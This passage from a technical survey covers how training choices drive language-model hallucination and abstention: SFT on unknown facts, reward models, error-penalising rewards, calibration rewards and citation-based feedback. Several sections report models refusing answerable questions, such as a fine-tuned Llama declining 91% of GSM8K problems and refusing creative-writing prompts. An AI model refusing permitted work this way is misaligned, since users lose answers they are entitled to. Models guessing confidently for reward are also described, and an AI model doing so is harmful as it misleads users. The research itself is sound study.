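Their two remedies follow from that diagnosis. The first updates only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. In the main experiment, the model then learned just 1% of the unknown facts and kept 93% accuracy on held-out facts, compared with 78% under ordinary SFT. The second, self-distillation, adds a KL term that keeps the model's output close to that of a copy saved early in fine-tuning, much as the KL penalty does in RLHF. With self-distillation, the model learned the new facts and lost only about two points of accuracy on the old ones. Both remedies also worked on Alpaca, a set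 of ordinary instructions and answers, where the drop from peak accuracy shrank from 7.4 points to 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training.

### What a model says about facts it never had

Those experiments measured questions that the model had once been able to answer. Schulman's argument is mainly about questions it never could, and the main evidence on those comes from Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. A model can't learn the right answer to an unfamiliar training question from anything it already knows, but it can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like. Its best blind guess is the single distribution

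$$P_{\text{unf}}(y) = \arg\min_{P(y)} \sum_{(x_i, s_i)\, \in\, D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}\big(P(y), s_i\big),$$

where $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar examples and $s_i$ is the target answer or reward for question $x_i$. The guess does not depend on the question. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on it whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

They tested this by changing only the unfamiliar training examples. In a multiple-choice experiment with Llama 2 7B, the correct answers to the familiar examples were spread evenly over A to D, while half the unfamiliar examples had the answer B and half C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C. In a trivia experiment, they relabelled the unfamiliar examples "I don't know". The model kept answering familiar questions and increasingly abstained on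 unfamiliar ones. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels regardless of familiarity, the model's abstentions no longer depended on whether a question was familiar.

In reinforcement learning, the models' default response to unfamiliar questions also changed with the reward. When a right answer earned 2 and a wrong one −3, the models guessed on these questions if abstaining also earned −3, and abstained if it earned 0. In the second case, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 60%.

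The best evidence from realistic training data comes from *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026). The researchers split crowd-written answers into individual claims, tested which ones the base model Qwen 3 4B could recall, and built three training sets with the same prompts. Each set had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and only the share of known factual claims in the answers differed. The researchers then asked the trained models for 500 biographies.

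| Known claims in training | Refusals out of 500 | Claims supported, in answers given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose other examples stayed within its knowledge refused often. Forgetting alone doesn't readily explain this, so the result supports Schulman's account of learned behaviour, though the two mechanisms can operate together. The half-unknown set did as much harm as the fully unknown one, perhaps because its answers still required the model to assert things it could not recall. However, answers in the 100% set were somewhat longer, and the test covers only one small model. None of these experiments involved requests for references, so they bear on invented citations only by analogy.

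### Testing what the model knows before fine-tuning

The findings suggest a procedure for preparing SFT data:

1. Ask the base model each training question several times, with varied worked examples in the prompt.
2. Estimate from the share of correct answers whether it knows the fact.
3. Remove the examples it doesn't know, relabel them as admissions of ignorance, or rewrite them without the unknown claims.

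Developers have to repeat the test for each new base model, because models may differ in which facts they learned in pretraining. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta matched the instruction data for Llama 3 to what the models had learned in pretraining.

R-Tuning, a method from Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, is a simple version. It asks the base model each training question once and compares the reply with the known answer. If they match, it adds "I am sure" after the answer in the training example, and otherwise "I am unsure". A variant needs no answer key to sort the questions. It samples ten replies, computes their entropy,

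$$u = -\sum_j p(a_j \mid q)\,\ln p(a_j \mid q),$$

where $p(a_j \mid q)$ is the share of replies to question $q$ that gave answer $a_j$, and marks the half of the questions with the most scattered replies as unsure. Both versions keep the true answer in the example, so the model still trains on facts it lacks. By Gekhman and colleagues' results that should do little harm here, since R-Tuning makes only one pass through the data. Another variant replaces the unknown answer altogether with a phrase such as "It is impossible to know".

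Replacing answers reduces the share of questions a model answers, and its accuracy on the questions it does answer doesn't reflect this. The next table converts the published rates into rounded outcomes per 100 questions. The R-Tuning rows are for LLaMA-13B on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, and MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test.

| Test | Ordinary SFT: right, wrong | Unknown answers replaced: right, wrong, abstained |
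| --- | --- | --- |
| Gekhman and colleagues, best checkpoint | 43, 57 | 36, 22, 41 |
| R-Tuning, ParaRel, subjects seen in training | 67, 33 | 38, 6, 56 |
| R-Tuning, ParaRel, new subjects | 42, 58 | 23, 7, 70 |
| R-Tuning, MMLU, subjects seen in training | 43, 57 | 24, 18, 57 |

In the second row, the model lost about one right answer for every wrong one it avoided, probably in part because it was asked each question only once. The base model answered just 42% of those test questions correctly, but 67% after ordinary fine-tuning, so the test will have labelled many facts as unknown that the model could learn to retrieve. Gekhman and colleagues tested each fact with 170 replies, and their model lost only seven right answers per 100 while avoiding 35 wrong ones. They also found that sampling with fewer prompts misclassified more known facts as unknown.

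Long answers mix known and unknown claims, so each claim has to be checked separately. In Becker and colleagues' method, Recall Rewrite, a stronger model writes five questions about each claim, and the base model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get a supporting reply and no more than two get a contradicting one. The stronger model then rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left. About 79% of the factual claims counted as known.

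On the 500 biographies, the rewriting cut unsupported claims from roughly 9,000 to 2,000, but it also halved the supported ones, from 5,061 to 2,561. The model refused 252 times, compared with four for ordinary SFT, mostly when asked about people on whom the ordinary model hallucinated. It also refused too often in a test of following instructions, turning down 30 of 541 prompts, most of them requests for creative writing. A milder filter, which drops claims that have low probability under the base model, removed about a third of the unsupported claims and kept 5,043 supported ones. A developer who needs to preserve coverage should probably start with this filter. Training on the base model's own answers to factual questions, as the FLAME method does at this stage, brought no improvement.

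Later training can have a similar effect. Becker and colleagues also tested the public checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, which refused 9 of the biographies after SFT, 200 after DPO and 229 after reinforcement learning with correctness rewards. The supported share of claims rose from 31% to 46% and then 52% over these stages, but hardly changed on a broader set of subjects. Comparing the checkpoints doesn't identify which training data caused the refusals, but preference training did reduce unsupported claims in this recent case.

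In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue that teaching a model to say "I don't know" hides its errors without correcting them and can make it lazy. They trace the problem to pretraining, where common facts crowd out rare ones, and propose strengthening the rare facts at that stage. The coverage figures support the concern about laziness. But no model will know every paper, and when a user asks for a source the model doesn't know, admitting this is better than inventing a title.

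### Reward models have the same blind spot

A reward model is also a fine-tuned language model, so it too gives a default output, in this case a score, for claims it cannot verify. Kang and colleagues trained reward models on sets in which every unfamiliar answer was correct, and these models gave high scores to unfamiliar answers whether they were true or false. When every unfamiliar answer in the training set was wrong, the models gave unfamiliar answers low scores.

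When knowledgeable people or a stronger model write the answers in ordinary preference data, many of the obscure claims in them are true. A reward model trained on these answers can easily learn to give obscure claims high scores whether or not they are true, much as one that can't tell real references from invented ones learns to favour any reference.

Kang and colleagues proposed a "conservative" reward model, trained on answers sampled from its own base model. Where the base model lacks knowledge, its answers are mostly false, so the reward model learns to give unfamiliar claims low scores. They compared it with a standard reward model trained on answers from GPT-3.5. An automatic fact-checker scored both sets of answers, adding 2 points for each true fact and subtracting 3 for each false one. They used each reward model to train Llama 2 7B.

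| Share of facts that were true | SFT only | RL, standard reward model | RL, conservative reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Film and book plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The two policies stated about the same number of true facts, so the conservative one did better because it stated fewer false ones. On unfamiliar subjects, the standard reward model scored the policy's answers far too high, while the conservative reward model did not. Part of the advantage may simply come from training the conservative reward model on text much like the answers it later scored. In either case, a developer should collect the reward model's training answers from the model being trained, and have a person or an automated system check their facts. The resulting reward model still can't recognise a true claim it wasn't trained on, so it will also penalise some real but obscure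 references.

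## Rewarding only correct answers teaches guessing: how to make abstention pay

A correctness reward uses a program to compare each answer with a known correct one, so it avoids a learned reward's tendency to miss false answers. It can still teach a model to fabricate, because it usually gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, whether a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose a user asks for the title of a dissertation, and the best title the model can produce has a 30% chance of being right. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, answering scores 0.3 on average and abstaining scores 0. Even a title with a 1% chance of being right scores 0.01 on average, more than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that if only right answers earn credit, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

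Charging for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs $L$ and abstaining earns 0, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns, on average,

$$p - (1-p)\,L, \qquad \text{which is positive only if} \quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence $t$, a developer sets the penalty to $L = t/(1-t)$.

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for an error | Average reward for a guess that is 30% likely to be right |
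| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 |

For a threshold of 0.75, the 2025 preprint gives a penalty of 2, but its formula yields 3. Penalizing wrong answers is a much older idea than language models. Several national exams, including India's JEE, take marks off for wrong answers so that candidates leave a question blank rather than guess.

A developer can get the same threshold without negative numbers by giving a reward of 1 for a right answer, $t$ for an abstention and 0 for an error. Subtracting $t$ from each reward and dividing by $1-t$ gives the penalty version. Under GRPO, which usually normalises rewards within each group of samples, the two versions produce identical updates.

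GRPO also makes it easy to see how the usual reward removes abstention. Suppose the model samples eight responses to one question: two right, five wrong and one "I don't know". With rewards of 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else, the average is 0.25, so the abstention falls below it and becomes less likely, as do the wrong answers. If all the attempts are wrong, every response gets 0 and nothing changes. This reward can therefore make abstention less likely but never more likely. With rewards of +1 for right answers, 0 for abstentions and −1 for wrong answers, the average in the same group is −0.375. The abstention is now above average, so it becomes more likely. This happens whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones.

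### Benchmarks reward guessing too

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, extend the argument from training rewards to benchmarks. Developers choose data, algorithms and final models partly by their benchmark scores, so a benchmark can encourage guessing even if no training run uses it as a reward. Nine of ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates replies from 1 to 10. The rating instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some hallucinations, so abstaining probably scores lower than guessing there too.

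They compared two of OpenAI's small reasoning models on SimpleQA's 4,326 short factual questions. The table gives percentages of all questions.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, told that errors cost nothing | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, told that errors cost nothing | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

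Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini makes nearly four times as many errors. When both models are prompted to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini ranks higher. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which add the scoring rule to each question of an existing benchmark. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, without dropping in the ranking for either.

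To test the proposal, they added a simple safeguard to four leading models of the time. The model answers twice, then judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The method relies on invented answers varying from one attempt to the next. (When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different dates.)

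Without a stated rubric, the safeguard lowered accuracy in all four models, for instance from 71% to 61% in Gemini 3 Pro. It also reduced errors, so the models scored higher when a point was deducted for each error. GPT-5's score, for example, rose from 0.05 to 0.28. With a stated rubric, the version with the safeguard scored higher at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is partly due to the design, because at that penalty the researchers replaced abstaining with picking the better of the two answers.

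The models also adjusted too little to the stated penalties. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so always abstaining would have scored higher.

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so an open rubric measures whether a model can adjust its guessing to a stated threshold, not how it behaves without one. Benchmark incentives also don't fully explain why some models abstain more than others. The same company released GPT-5-mini and o4-mini within months of each other, and leaderboards were much the same for both, yet GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of questions and o4-mini on 3%. Leaderboards may discourage developers from training models to abstain, but they clearly don't prevent it. Some newer benchmarks, such as AA-Omniscience, do penalise errors.

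### Did reasoning training make models guess more?

Developers train reasoning models largely with correctness rewards, so the calculation predicts that they will abstain less. But in the first evidence, from OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini declined to answer more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI suggested that the extra reasoning might help the o1 models recognise what they didn't know.

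Opinion shifted in April 2025, when OpenAI (2025) published the system card (a report on safety tests) for o3 and o4-mini. It included results on PersonQA, which tests models on publicly known facts about people. The next table gives OpenAI's figures as percentages. The card doesn't list abstentions, so the "no answer" rows are calculated by subtracting the two published rates from 100%, assuming both are shares of all questions.

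| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PersonQA: right | 47 | 59 | 36 |
| PersonQA: wrong | 16 | 33 | 48 |
| PersonQA: no answer | 37 | 8 | 16 |
| SimpleQA: right | 47 | 49 | 20 |
| SimpleQA: wrong | 44 | 51 | 79 |
| SimpleQA: no answer | 9 | 0 | 1 |

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly because small models know less. It attributed o3's result to the model making more claims overall, both right and wrong, and said the cause needed more research. The PersonQA results fit that explanation. Per hundred questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong, so the extra answers were right about 41% of the time. Giving them raises the score when a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, but lowers it under any threshold above 0.41.

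This is weak evidence that reasoning training causes guessing, because o1 was a reasoning model too. Willison (2025) also pointed out that PersonQA is an internal test that OpenAI had shared few details about, and doubted that the change deserved its headlines. The rise was much smaller on SimpleQA.

Two academic studies followed in May 2025 and seemed to contradict each other. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families and found that the reasoning models hallucinated far more on all three benchmarks. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao et al., 2025) found that it depended on the training. Four models trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning became more accurate on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, another set of factual questions. Models trained only with reinforcement learning, or only with SFT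 on a stronger model's reasoning, did worse than their ordinary counterparts.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Four of Li and Ng's six reasoning models had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning, with no reinforcement learning of their own, and Yao and colleagues also found that such models get worse. The studies disagree about the other two, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, but they measured different things in those models.

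Yao and colleagues reported accuracy. Li and Ng reported the share of untruthful answers on two of their benchmarks, TruthfulQA and its Chinese counterpart HalluQA, and TruthfulQA counts a refusal as truthful. A model's errors are whatever is left after its right answers and abstentions, so

$$\text{change in errors} = \text{abstentions lost} - \text{right answers gained}.$$

On PersonQA, o3 made 17 more errors per hundred questions than o1, even though its accuracy was higher. The types of questions also differed across benchmarks. TruthfulQA uses questions that invite popular misconceptions, while in HaluEval, Li and Ng's third benchmark, the model only picks the factual answer from two candidates. In SimpleQA and TriviaQA, the model must recall a fact.

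Li and Ng also offer a theory of why rewarding only the final answer leads to hallucination. When the chance $p$ of a right answer is small, most samples produce no learning signal and a few produce a large one. The variance of the update is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so the noise is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ times the average update, or about ten times when $p$ is 1%. The model also has to keep trying varied outputs to find a right answer. If it settles on one wrong answer and never samples another, every reward is 0 and no update moves it away.

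These arguments better explain why a model might fail to learn a right answer than why it would hallucinate more than before. They also don't cover abstention. Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval questions that DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, and traced most of the errors to a false step in the reasoning, which is a different fault from guessing. Their remedy, FSPO, therefore scores the individual steps.

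*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems made models less likely to refuse questions that have no answer. The reward did nothing to discourage overconfident answers. The paper proposes adding synthetic, unsolvable maths problems to the training data, so that declining is sometimes the right response.

Researchers still dispute the value of a full pipeline. In models that reason about images, *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) found the reverse of Yao and colleagues' order. On four tests of perception, the original model did best, the model trained with reinforcement learning alone came next, and the model trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning did worst. A later survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more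 but treats the effect of a complete pipeline as an open question. Most of these studies compare finished models that differ in several ways, so they are weaker evidence about the cause than experiments that start from one model and change only the reward.

### Scoring abstention separately

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *TruthRL*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. One version of each model got +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, which under GRPO is the same as 1 and 0. The other version got +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5.

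Each cell below gives the percentages of questions the model got right, got wrong and left unanswered, averaged over the four sets. "With documents" means the model also received retrieved text, some of which may be irrelevant.

| | Before training | Right or not | Right, abstain, wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, from memory | 32.1, 53.1, 14.8 | 36.7, 63.3, 0.0 | 31.0, 20.5, 48.5 |
| Llama, with documents | 37.7, 54.1, 8.2 | 52.2, 47.7, 0.1 | 44.4, 18.8, 36.8 |
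| Qwen, from memory | 22.7, 61.4, 15.9 | 28.6, 70.6, 0.8 | 18.6, 12.9, 68.5 |
| Qwen, with documents | 38.6, 46.5, 14.9 | 47.9, 50.1, 2.0 | 37.6, 14.6, 47.8 |

In every row, the two-way reward nearly eliminated abstention, as the calculation predicts, and raised accuracy. Errors rose in three rows but fell for Llama with documents, where the model gained 14.5 correct answers per hundred questions and lost only 8.1 abstentions. A correctness reward can therefore lower the error rate if it adds more correct answers than it removes abstentions, which may partly explain why studies of reasoning models disagree.

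The three-way reward cut errors by more than half in every row. Its accuracy was 6 to 10 points lower than with the two-way reward. Compared with the untrained model, its accuracy was higher in one row and at most about four points lower in the others. On a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, Llama trained with the three-way reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the version trained with the two-way reward answered nearly all of them wrongly. Three judge models gave similar scores, so the result doesn't depend on one lenient judge.

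Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, which directly tests the threshold rule. Suppose a right answer scores +1, an error −1 and an abstention $a$, and the model has probability $p$ of being right. Answering then has the higher expected reward when $2p - 1 > a$, so the threshold for $p$ is $(1+a)/2$. The results are for Llama on CRAG with documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
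| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Each step up makes the model abstain more, and the price of an avoided error rises. Going from −0.5 to 0 cost 1.1 right answers per hundred questions and avoided 7.5 wrong ones. Going from 0 to +0.5 cost 6.1 right answers and avoided only 3.6 wrong ones. About 63% of the answers given up in that last step were right, which is where they should fall if the threshold moved from 50% to 75%. (These are separate training runs, so small differences may be noise.)

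Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best setting. That conclusion depends on their score, which is right answers minus wrong ones, with no points for abstentions. The score therefore has the same threshold for answering as the 0 setting. If it gave half a point for each abstention, the +0.5 model would win by 51.6 to 49.2. The experiment can't show how bad an error is, so a developer has to decide that before choosing the reward.

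Wei and colleagues also tried a more elaborate version of the three-way reward, which did slightly worse. Before training, they sampled 256 answers to each question and marked the question as unknown if none was right. They then changed the reward to give +1 for abstaining on unknown questions. This lowered Llama's average score with documents from 25.6 to 23.2. They suspect that the labels went out of date as the model learned. The plain three-way reward avoids this problem because each new group of samples reflects what the model can do at that point in training.

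### Rewarding honest confidence

An abstention throws away a guess that might have been useful. The alternative is to let the model answer and make it state how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. After reasoning, the model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c = 1$ for a right answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

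$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade predictions such as a 70% chance of rain. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward works out as

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \big[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$, so stating the true confidence is best and earns $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the best answer to give is the one most likely to be correct.

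If the model has a 30% chance of getting the dissertation title right, it earns 0.09 on average by stating 30% confidence and −0.27 by stating 90%. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0, as would "I don't know" with the same confidence if the grader marks it as wrong. Answering with honest confidence is therefore always at least as good as abstaining, so the model still gives the doubtful title but labels it as 30% likely.

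The reward needs both parts. With the Brier score alone, an honest 30% answer would earn −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn 0. Some other confidence scores fail even when combined with a correctness reward. If a logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, the honest 30% answer would earn about −0.31 on average, still less than the 0 for a deliberate error. Damani and colleagues prove that the combination works for suitably scaled scores that have a limit, which the logarithmic score lacks.

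They trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. A third of the examples included both paragraphs, a third were missing one, and a third were missing both, so that the model would often lack the evidence. The calibration error here uses the model's stated confidence.

| | HotpotQA: right | Calibration error | Six other test sets: right | Calibration error |
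| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training with the correctness reward improved calibration on the kind of question used in training and worsened it on other kinds. RLCR was better calibrated on both, with almost no loss of accuracy, but it did not reduce errors. Damani and colleagues have no category for abstention, so 37.9% of RLCR's HotpotQA answers count as wrong, compared with 37.0% for the correctness reward. On maths problems, RLCR got 72.7% right with a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 72.9% and 0.26 for the correctness reward.

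The improvement comes mostly from the reward. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its own uncertainty reduced calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR without that analysis reached 0.09 with less than half the tokens of the full version.

In principle, a developer can choose a well-calibrated model's confidence threshold after training. The same model could serve an application for lawyers that hides every answer below 90% and a brainstorming tool that shows them all. But on unfamiliar test sets the stated confidence was off by 21 points on average, so answers labelled 75% might be right only a little over half the time.

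Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that assigns 62% confidence to every answer and is right 62% of the time has no calibration error, but a filter couldn't use its confidence to choose which answers to hide. On HotpotQA, a randomly chosen right answer from RLCR has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50%, or chance, for the ordinary model. A filter based on RLCR's confidence would still hide many right answers and show many wrong ones.

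Kalai and colleagues also object to relying on calibration because a model that always answers wrongly and states a confidence of 0% is perfectly calibrated, and some users would ignore the warning. An invented reference labelled "30% likely" can still end up in a bibliography without the label. For citations, abstaining is usually safer. A confidence reward is more useful where a tentative answer has some value and the label will stay attached to it.

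### Abstaining on questions the model could answer

A penalty for errors can make a model abstain too often, and a low error rate will not reveal the problem. The worst case in Wei and colleagues' experiments came from supervised training. They took the questions that Llama had failed in all 256 samples, set the target answer to "I don't know", and fine-tuned the model on the result, a form of R-Tuning. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems not used in the training, the original model got 83.0% right. The fine-tuned model abstained on 91.3% and got 2.4% right. Its error rate was 6.4%, the lowest of any method they tried. The model trained with the three-way reward abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

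To detect this, a developer can ask the questions again with an instruction to guess. If the model abstained correctly, the answers it withheld should be right less often than the threshold. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that errors carried no penalty, it answered about 62 more SimpleQA questions per hundred and got about 6 of them (9%) right. That is below any ordinary threshold, so the model had been right to abstain on most of them.

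A rougher version of the test compares two training runs. In Wei and colleagues' four settings, the model trained with the three-way reward gave 12 to 22 fewer right answers for every hundred extra abstentions. Answering those questions would have earned more reward than abstaining only if the rate had been above 50%. An average can hide a group of easy questions that the model wrongly declines, so the test should also cover each subject separately, including some that the training left out, such as GSM8K.

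Overshooting can reinforce itself during training. Early on, a model may be right less often than the threshold on most questions, including some that it could learn to answer. The error penalty then favours abstaining, and a model that abstains gets no practice at answering. If every sample in a group abstains, the rewards are all equal and give GRPO no learning signal. With eight samples per question and a 99% chance of abstaining on each, only about 8% of groups contain at least one attempt. At 99.9%, fewer than 1% do. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) addresses this kind of collapse under error penalties and proposes a repair. It argues that abstention can also disable the KL penalty, so developers can't rely on that to reverse the collapse.

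Much of the work from 2026 focuses on setting the reward for abstaining more carefully. The simplest approach is to tune a single value for that reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. Teaching the model to abstain through supervised training beforehand also helped, if done carefully.

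A method by Wu and colleagues, described in *TIAR* (2026), lets the user set a risk level $t$ between 0 and 1 and gives a reward of $2t - 1$ for abstaining. If right and wrong answers earn +1 and −1, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining exactly when the probability $p$ of being right exceeds $t$, so this is Kalai and colleagues' rule in another form. *TIAR* objects that users have to set $t$ themselves, and instead adapts the reward to the difficulty of each question automatically.

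*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) takes a similar approach with models that search the web before answering. It estimates the chance $p^*$ that the model will get a question right and sets the reward for refusing to $1 - p^*$. At an estimate of 0.3, refusing earns 0.7 and answering earns 0.3 on average. At 0.8, refusing earns only 0.2. Two further terms keep the model from refusing too often. The first is a minimum on the estimated chance, for example 5%, which would cap the reward for refusing very hard questions at 0.95. The second is a penalty, computed over the whole batch, that lowers the reward for refusing when the policy starts to collapse.

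*KARL* (2026) also bases the reward on an estimate of what the model knows. It argues that methods that score confidence or knowledge but don't explicitly reward abstaining often leave hallucination rates high. RLCR's unchanged error rate on HotpotQA is consistent with this. *KARL* still describes the balance between giving useful answers and avoiding errors as underexplored.

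## Human feedback that checks claims against sources

Rewards that score an answer as right or wrong need an answer key. Open-ended questions such as "Why do strawberries have their seeds on the outside?" don't have one, so training on them still depends on people's judgements, or on a reward model that learned from those judgements. Raters who judge only the text often favour long, confident answers, and most don't have time to look up every claim.

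Researchers have tried to make it easier for raters to check claims against sources. Some put evidence next to each answer. Others asked raters to judge one sentence at a time, or to correct the answers instead of ranking them.

### Quotations next to the answer

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model types commands to search Bing, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. The browser saves each quotation with the page's title and site, and the model then writes its answer from the question and the saved quotations. The model learned to use the commands by imitating about 6,000 sessions in which people answered questions with the same browser. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5, a dataset drawn from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

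Raters then made about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, each shown with its quotations. Under the full procedure, they rated how trustworthy the sources were and how well each claim was supported before giving an overall verdict. A claim counted as supported if a reliable source backed it or if it was common knowledge, so raters didn't have to do their own research. Unsupported information counted most in the verdict, ahead of whether the answer addressed the question, whereas InstructGPT's labelers had put helpfulness first.

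Nakano and colleagues used only the overall verdict to train the reward model. They tried training it to predict some of the other ratings as well, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. For most of the project, the claim-by-claim steps were optional in 90% of comparisons.

Nakano and colleagues got the best results by having the largest model write 64 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. Raters preferred these answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. These figures measure preference rather than accuracy. The researchers did not test directly whether hallucination fell, because labelers had trouble spotting subtle cases.

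Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, gave raters the narrower task of deciding only whether a quotation supports an answer. Their system, DeepMind's GopherCite, reads pages that Google returns for the question, then writes a short answer, the title of a page and a quotation from that page, in a fixed format. While it writes the quotation, a program allows only text that appears in the page, so the model cannot invent one.

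Raters marked each of two answers as plausible if it was a reasonable reply, and as supported if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. Then they chose between the two. The reward model learned from 33,242 rated pairs to predict both the raters' choice and whether each answer was plausible and supported. Like the raters, it received the quotation but not the rest of the page.

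The table gives the percentage of answers that raters found both plausible and supported. Natural Questions is a set of short factual questions.

| | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT, one answer | 50 | 36 |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 61 | 46 |
| SFT, best of 64 answers by reward | 80 | 58 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (Natural Questions) or 16 (ELI5) | 75 | 67 |

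Human-written answers to Natural Questions, paired with passages people picked as evidence, reached 83.5%. The test sets had only 115 and 121 questions, too few to rank the last two rows reliably, but choosing the best of many answers clearly helped.

Menick and colleagues trained GopherCite to answer every question. To let it decline, they set a minimum reward and replaced any answer that scored below it with "I don't know". When it attempted 70% of the questions, just over 90% of its Natural Questions answers and just over 80% of its ELI5 answers were plausible and supported. The next table rounds these rates to 90% and 80% and shows the outcomes per 100 questions, where "good" means plausible and supported.

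| | Answering everything: good, bad | Answering 70%: good, bad, declined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 80, 20 | 63, 7, 30 |
| ELI5 | 67, 33 | 56, 14, 30 |

On ELI5, the system gave up 11 good answers to avoid 19 bad ones. On Natural Questions, it gave up 17 good answers to avoid 13 bad ones, which is worthwhile only if the harm from a bad answer is at least 1.3 times the benefit of a good one.

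### A real quotation can support a false answer

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and cited a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as plausible and supported.

Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, and raters found 59% of its answers plausible and supported. When raters judged the same answers without the quotations, against a list of trusted answers, only 22% were both true and informative. The original Gopher model, which cited nothing, scored 21% on the second measure.

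WebGPT did better on the same benchmark, with 54% of its answers both true and informative. One possible reason is that its raters judged how trustworthy the sources were. GopherCite's raters saw the page title but not the web address, and were told to assume that Wikipedia is always correct. The two systems also used different models and search engines, so the comparison doesn't show how much the instructions mattered. WebGPT still sometimes quoted highly unreliable pages, including one it cited to support the claim that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

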